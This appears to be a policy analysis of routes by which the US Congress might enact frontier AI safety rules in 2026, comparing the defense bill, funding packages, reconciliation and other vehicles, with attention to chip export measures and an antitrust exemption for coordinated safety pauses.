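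Some of what they describe happened to AI in 2026. The Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation made AI look less like a race to win and more like a danger to control, and new bodies took up the issue. Hawley's inquiry into OpenAI, for example, belongs to a subcommittee on disaster management, according to LaCasse. But this change in how AI is seen does not guarantee a law. Congress also treated AI as a danger in 2023, and within two years it was holding hearings on how to win the AI race.

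The theory also fits AI imperfectly because no small group had long controlled frontier AI policy in Washington. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied early state AI policy through a survey of 129 state legislators and case studies in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad support in both parties, partly because AI had no settled coalitions, obvious committee or established party positions for legislators to follow.

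Jacobson and colleagues identify four developments that can end such a period: rival definitions of the problem, disagreement about policy tools, the involvement of organized interests, and a fight over which committee or agency takes charge. All four were visible in Congress by December 2026. The researchers' evidence comes from state legislatures, but it suggests attention can also do harm by giving legislators a reason to take sides.

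### What happens when the president takes a side?

In *Beyond Ideology* (2009), Frances Lee found that senators split along party lines more often on issues the president had put on his agenda, even after she accounted for the subject of the vote. Ideology alone could not explain the difference. Members of the president's party gain when he succeeds, and the other party gains when he fails, whatever they think of the policy.

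Trump's attacks on AI safety warnings in September should therefore have made Republican senators less willing to support a bill. No Senate vote has tested this, and Thune and Cruz kept negotiating anyway. Republican voters did not all follow the president either. In the September 15 and 16 poll, just after Trump's posts, 77 percent of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40 percent approved of his AI policy. Since 42 percent were not sure about the policy, many could still be persuaded either way.

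There are signs of a wider split. Republicans and Democrats had roughly the same opinion of AI companies in 2024, but by May 2026 Republicans had become more favorable and Democrats much less favorable, according to The Washington Times (2026). The change happened while the president was promoting the industry, as Lee's theory would predict. But electricity prices and technology executives' political donations could have had the same effect.

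A president's support for a bill does not always turn the other party against it. The Trump family backed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and almost every Democrat voted for it. Democrats had little to gain from defending people who publish intimate images without consent. They have more to gain from a fight over AI safety, because they had a 13-point lead on AI in a Quinnipiac poll and most voters disapprove of how Trump has handled it. Some Democrats may prefer to keep that advantage until 2028.

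Trump also offered Republicans an alternative to legislation. On September 29 he announced an agreement in which technology executives voluntarily accepted outside safety assessments and stricter internal controls, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Republican senators can now tell worried voters that the president has acted, but they would have a reason to make the agreement binding if a company broke it.

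### Do bills pass more easily when few people are watching?

Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias argued in *The Rise and Importance of Secret Congress* (2021) that Congress does much of its bipartisan work on subjects that get little news coverage. When voters aren't watching, neither party expects to win or lose an election over a bill, so members can bargain over its contents. The 2024 data broker law fits this account, since it passed the House unanimously with far less coverage than the TikTok bill.

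Frontier AI no longer attracts little notice. Claims Journal reports that many candidates from both parties ran against the expansion of AI in the midterms. Some parts of a safety program still do, such as legal authority for the federal testing center and protection for whistleblowers. Drawing on the failure of the privacy bills, the R Street Institute similarly argues that narrow measures have the best chance and that a bill covering every concern about AI would be too broad to pass.

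Obscurity has a drawback for supporters of binding duties. Developers would follow an obscure bill closely even if voters did not, and their lobbyists could weaken it without embarrassing anyone. The FRONTIER Act received much less attention in July than AI safety did in September, and House leaders did not bring it to a vote. Sarah Binder's data are also evidence against a general rule that quiet issues do better, because Congress deadlocked somewhat less often on the issues the New York Times discussed most.

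The theories conflict most directly over what sponsors should do with a crisis. Baumgartner and Jones's account suggests that sponsors should publicize it, while Bazelon and Yglesias's argument suggests that publicity will turn the bill into a party contest. Both effects appeared within about two weeks in September 2026. Coxon's resignation gave the Senate talks momentum, and the alarm surrounding it prompted Trump to publicly oppose new rules.

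Sponsors can reduce the conflict by settling the details before the next crisis, as CIRCIA's supporters did before Russia invaded Ukraine. Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had not agreed on a text when Coxon resigned.

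## Which legislative vehicle could carry the rules?

Sponsors who agree on a text early still have to get it to a vote, and floor time is scarce. They have six routes, and in each one different people decide what goes into the law.

| Route | Senate votes needed | Who decides what goes in | Technology measure that got through | Technology measure that didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bill | 60 to end debate | Committee chair and majority leader | FOSTA, 2018 | Klobuchar's antitrust bill, 2022 |
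| Unanimous consent | No senator objects | Any senator can stop it | TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2025 | KOSA, September 2026 |
| NDAA | 60 to end debate | Armed services leaders, usually with other committees' consent | AI research act, 2021 | GAIN AI Act on chip sales, 2025 |
| Government funding package | 60 to end debate | Party leaders and appropriations committees | CIRCIA, 2022 | TAKE IT DOWN Act, December 2024 |
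| Budget reconciliation | Simple majority | Committees named in a budget resolution, within the Byrd rule | Energy Department money for AI research, 2025 | Moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 |
| Renewal of an expiring law | 60, or no objection | Committee that oversees the law | Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act extension, 2025 | Quantum renewal, still pending |

### Could a bill pass on its own?

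A separate bill can cover any subject, but it takes a lot of Senate time. The majority leader may need cloture twice, and if the leader files the first motion on a Monday, the final vote may not come until the middle of the following week. Schumer, who never brought the antitrust bills to a vote, will be majority leader from January.

The Senate can pass a bill in minutes by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote. Party leaders first ask every senator's office whether anyone objects, and one objection is enough to block the bill. The TAKE IT DOWN Act passed the Senate this way, but Rand Paul alone blocked an attempt to pass KOSA the same way. A developer that dislikes a rule needs to persuade only one senator to object, so this route suits measures that impose no binding requirements.

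### How does the defense bill carry other measures?

The Armed Services Committee in each chamber writes its own version of the NDAA. In the House, the Rules Committee chooses which amendments get a floor vote. In the Senate, the Armed Services chair combines amendments accepted by senior members of both parties into one manager's amendment, so the Senate can adopt them together. The leaders of the two committees then negotiate a final text, often without a formal conference, and each chamber normally votes on it without amending it.

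When a measure falls under another committee's jurisdiction, armed services leaders usually add it to the NDAA only if that committee's leaders agree. This custom gives those leaders an informal veto. For a frontier AI bill, they would include Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Brett Guthrie and Frank Pallone on House Energy and Commerce. Attaching the bill to the NDAA would save floor time but would not settle the disagreement that stalled the September talks.

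Trade and technology measures fit the NDAA if their sponsors can connect them to national security. The Senate's fiscal 2026 version included limits on government dealings with biotechnology companies linked to the Chinese military, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Senate Passes Defense Policy Bill*. The chip export rules now being negotiated for the fiscal 2027 bill more closely resemble frontier AI rules, because they would stop a leading American company from selling some of its products.

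### What has happened to the fiscal 2027 defense bill?

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the NDAA in June after a 14-hour debate (Washington Examiner, *House Armed Services Committee advances $1.15 trillion NDAA after 14 hour debate*, 2026). The bill then ran into disputes unrelated to AI. On July 14, Senate Democrats voted against starting debate on the Senate version because they opposed the war in Iran and the bill's cost.

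The House passed its version of the defense bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. House Republicans had arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, a voter identification bill that lacked the votes to pass the Senate, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). Trump had said he would not sign any other legislation until Congress sent him that act.

Meanwhile, senators had agreed to put three chip measures in the manager's amendment, according to a news report reproduced in *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). The terms below are as *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) described them on December 4.

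| Measure | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months, restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips |
| MATCH Act | Give allies 150 days to match US limits on sales of chipmaking equipment, and require US permission to service restricted machines in China |
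| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad |

### Can companies still get the chip measures removed?

Opponents of the GAIN AI Act kept it out of last year's defense bill. The act would have made chipmakers fill American orders before selling advanced chips to China. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reported that the Senate passed its version of the defense bill by 77 to 20 in October 2025 with the act included. The act was in a package of supposedly noncontroversial amendments, but Nvidia and the White House opposed it. The House version had no matching provision, so negotiators could drop the act without taking anything away from the House. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported on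 December 3 that they had dropped it.

The industry tried again this year. In September, groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, urged congressional leaders to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defense bill. They argued that even the impression of government control over American technology would damage trust in it abroad, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Anthropic was a notable exception to the industry's lobbying. The Dutch government also objected to the MATCH Act on behalf of ASML, which makes chipmaking machines. Former Republican congressman Tiahrt argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that the chip measures would harm the American industry.

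A scandal then weakened Nvidia's position. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China, though he soon returned. Speaker Mike Johnson said on November 12 that consensus for limiting chip exports was growing (The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). Days later the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole in its controls. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal.

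Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that his company had obeyed the rules. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, reported that Trump had called Huang twice during his absence from the company. Despite the president's support for Huang, the committee's Republican chair, Tim Scott, approved the three measures that same day. Faisal, citing Bloomberg, reported that Scott's was the last approval negotiators needed.

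Negotiators had not published the final defense bill by December 4, though Bloomberg expected it within days. They could still drop the measures, and both chambers still have to vote on the bill. The White House gave congressional staff its views on the measures in late October, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s Next Headache*. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that Trump might have to bargain.

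If the measures become law, they will show that the defense bill can carry binding rules that a major American company fought. But their sponsors had advantages that sponsors of frontier AI rules lack. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of all three measures with wide bipartisan support, including a 42 to 0 vote on chip tracking, and Schumer sponsored the Senate's MATCH Act. Nvidia also had less to lose than before, because it had already told investors not to expect revenue from China, though it still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in its latest quarter.

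### Would the defense bill let AI companies cooperate on safety?

If two rival developers agreed to hold back a dangerous model, a court could treat the agreement as an illegal restraint on competition. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the defense bill earlier this year. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, appear to have led the effort.

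Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, offered a detailed version for the House bill in June. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026) would let companies share information and assistance to reduce certain AI risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI if they first notified the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission in writing. The risks include chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber weapons, loss of control over a model, and AI that improves itself in ways that could lead to those dangers.

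If sued, companies that used the exemption would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only for safety. The two agencies could also ask a court to stop an agreement they considered anticompetitive. These conditions address the main worry, that large developers might present a cartel as a safety pact to hold back smaller rivals. The amendment expressly rules out price-fixing and boycotts when companies share information, but that clause doesn't cover joint delays. The officials reviewing the notices would therefore have to judge whether a proposed pause went further than the danger required.

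The exemption would let developers slow down together but would not require it, so a company that refused to join could keep training its next model. That makes the exemption much easier to pass than a power to block models, and it would be useful even if Congress passed nothing else. As of December 4, it was not public whether the negotiated text included the exemption.

### Could the rules travel with government funding?

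Congress is supposed to pass 12 annual spending bills before the fiscal year begins on October 1. It often misses the deadline, extends existing spending levels with a stopgap law, and then combines several bills into one package. The appropriations committees write the spending sections, and party leaders decide which unrelated measures to add. House and Senate rules discourage new policy in ordinary spending bills, but leaders usually waive or avoid those rules for a final package.

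The fiscal 2027 bills are late. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a draft on November 15, more than six weeks into the fiscal year. Delays can leave agencies on stopgap funding for a whole year, as happened to the military for the first time in fiscal 2025, according to the committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. A stopgap normally funds existing programs at their old level, so it would not give the federal testing center a larger budget.

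Funding packages can also carry permanent duties, as one did in 2022 when it included CIRCIA. Members fear missing the funding deadline because it would cause a shutdown. A year can have several such deadlines, while the NDAA has one. But leaders can drop a measure from a package quickly, as they did with the TAKE IT DOWN Act in December 2024.

### Why does the Byrd rule keep regulation out of reconciliation?

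Reconciliation starts with a budget resolution, which both chambers adopt by simple majority and the president doesn't sign. In the resolution, Congress instructs particular committees to change spending or taxes by set amounts. Those committees write the provisions, and the budget committees combine them into a bill. The Senate limits debate on that bill to 20 hours, so opponents can't filibuster it.

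The Byrd rule limits what a majority can pass through budget reconciliation by barring "extraneous" provisions. A provision is extraneous if it doesn't change federal spending or revenue, or if its effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its policy purpose. Other tests include whether it adds to deficits in later years. Any senator can object to a provision, and the presiding officer, on the parliamentarian's advice, decides whether it must come out. Keeping a provision ruled extraneous takes 60 votes, the same number as cloture.

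Of the Byrd rule's tests, the "merely incidental" test excludes the most regulation. In 2021 Democrats tried to raise the federal minimum wage to $15 through reconciliation. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the increase would add $54 billion to deficits over ten years, but the parliamentarian advised that it broke the rule because its main purpose was to set wages. A duty to report AI incidents would affect the budget far less, through the cost of a small office and revenue from occasional fines.

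Congress can get closer to regulation in a reconciliation bill by writing a rule as a tax or a condition on funding. In 2022 Democrats used reconciliation to charge oil and gas companies for excess methane emissions. A similar AI provision might tax revenue from frontier models that had not passed an outside audit, though it is unclear how the parliamentarian would treat it. Republicans postponed the methane charge for ten years in their own 2025 reconciliation law, so rules made this way may last only until the other party takes power.

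Senate Republicans wrote the moratorium on state AI laws as a condition on federal money. Such a condition is a weak way to regulate developers, because they can decline the money.

Reconciliation can fund a testing center more easily. The 2025 law, for example, gave the Energy Department $150 million for AI models for science. But such funding is provided only once, and Senate appropriators complained in their fiscal 2027 statement that "one-time infusions of cash" can't replace steady funding. Democrats will have enough votes in 2027 to pass a reconciliation bill without Republican help, since it can't be filibustered, but Trump could veto it.

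### Could an expiring law carry the rules?

Some laws end on a fixed date unless Congress renews them, and the people who rely on them press for a vote. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share information about cyber threats. It lapsed on October 1, 2025, after Paul, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for it, objected to a quick renewal because he wanted changes. Congress revived the law that November through January 30, 2026, and then extended it to September 30.

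The law's subject is close to AI incident reporting, and Latta's antitrust amendment borrows some of its definitions. A renewal of several years could give developers the same legal protection for reports about dangerous models and require them to file those reports in return. The protection would give companies a reason to accept the duty. But businesses that only want their existing protection back would resist anything that slowed the renewal.

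This vehicle also has trouble passing on its own. Both extensions passed as part of government funding laws, so an AI provision would still have needed the approval of the leaders who assembled those laws. The quantum renewal could carry the testing center, because both programs involve NIST and Cantwell sponsors the renewal, but that bill is still waiting for a floor vote.

### Which route suits which rule?

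The ranking below estimates how likely each route is to produce a law in the next Congress, with 1 the most likely. It doesn't measure how good that law would be.

| Route | Create and fund a testing body | Mandatory incident reporting | Power to block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDAA | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Government funding package | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Unanimous consent | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Renewal of an expiring law | 4 | 3 | 4 |
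| Separate bill | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Reconciliation | 6, money only | Barred | Barred |

A testing body needs both legal authority and money. The NDAA is the best vehicle for the authority because the 2021 NDAA carried a similar program, the National AI Initiative, and testing for weapons risks has an obvious defense purpose. The House Science Committee's unanimous vote for the testing center would help with the necessary approvals. The money would still have to come through a funding bill, which can take a long time, as it did for the chip subsidies. Sponsors could also put both parts in one funding package. A separate bill would probably get 60 votes easily, but a Senate leader has little reason to spend a week on a program that costs $20 million a year.

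For incident reporting, a funding package ranks just ahead of the NDAA because CIRCIA became law in one after it was left out of the defense bill. That is only one case, but funding deadlines also come up more often, which gives sponsors more chances. Unanimous consent ranks low because reporting rules impose costs on companies, although the Senate did once pass its version of CIRCIA that way.

A power to block models doesn't have good odds by any route while Trump can veto it. The annual defense bill (the NDAA) is the best route because it is hard to veto. When Trump vetoed it in December 2020, the House overrode him by 322 to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13. A power to block only models that fail tests for nuclear, biological or cyber weapons would fit the bill's subject. Sponsors could also let Congress review decisions, an idea from the AI Overwatch Act, and this might attract members who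 distrust the president's discretion.

Even so, Cruz or another committee leader could keep a blocking power out of the NDAA. A separate bill is the second choice because it doesn't need the approval of a committee's senior Republican, but it would need 67 senators to override a Trump veto. The NDAA's drafters can drop a disputed clause to protect the rest of the bill, but that clause may be the entire purpose of a separate bill.

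### What are the objections to must-pass bills?

Members often get only a few days to read a defense or funding bill that runs to thousands of pages, and they can't vote against one section. Rules on who may release the most powerful AI models deserve more attention than that. Defenders of this route can point to the House committee's 14 hours of debate in June and to the committee votes on the chip bills before anyone attached them to the NDAA. But negotiators later changed those chip bills in private. They shortened the ban on Blackwell sales from two years to 18 months and replaced a ban on servicing some equipment with a requirement to get permission. Sponsors of an AI bill could partly answer this objection by holding a hearing and a markup first and using the must-pass bill only for the final vote.

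Another objection is that the people who write the defense bill specialize in defense and may lack expertise in other subjects, as a dispute over air safety in December 2025 illustrates. After a collision between an Army helicopter and a passenger jet killed 67 people, the armed services leaders included a measure in the bill requiring safety technology on military flights around Washington, with exemptions for national security. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, said the measure would expose the public to unacceptable risks. The leaders kept it anyway, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawmakers Spar Over Air Crash Safety Tech in Defense Bill* (2025).

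The usual reply is that committees with the right expertise have to approve measures on their subjects, as Scott's committee did for chips, but the air safety case shows that this protection can fail. For frontier AI, armed services members would be well placed to judge weapons tests, but they have less experience auditing private companies or protecting whistleblowers. They might also prefer to put the testers inside the national security agencies, which Trahan wants to avoid. Weapons testing is therefore a better candidate for the NDAA than a complete safety law.

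Sponsors should worry most that negotiators will remove the rules late in the process. Opponents can defeat a measure in private by convincing one negotiator that it endangers the larger bill. Negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act this way after 77 senators had voted for the bill containing it. The same weakness helped supporters of AI safety rules when the attempt to override state AI laws in last year's defense bill failed in the final talks, where members of the defense committees resisted it, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

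A measure that is removed can still pass later. Congress left the Biosecure Act, the source of the biotechnology limits, out of one defense bill and put a modified version in the next. Banks lost the GAIN AI Act in 2025 and came back with a stricter measure, this time with Scott's approval and a scandal that helped his case. Negotiators also find it harder to quietly drop a measure that members have already voted on by itself, as they have with chip tracking but not with the FRONTIER Act.
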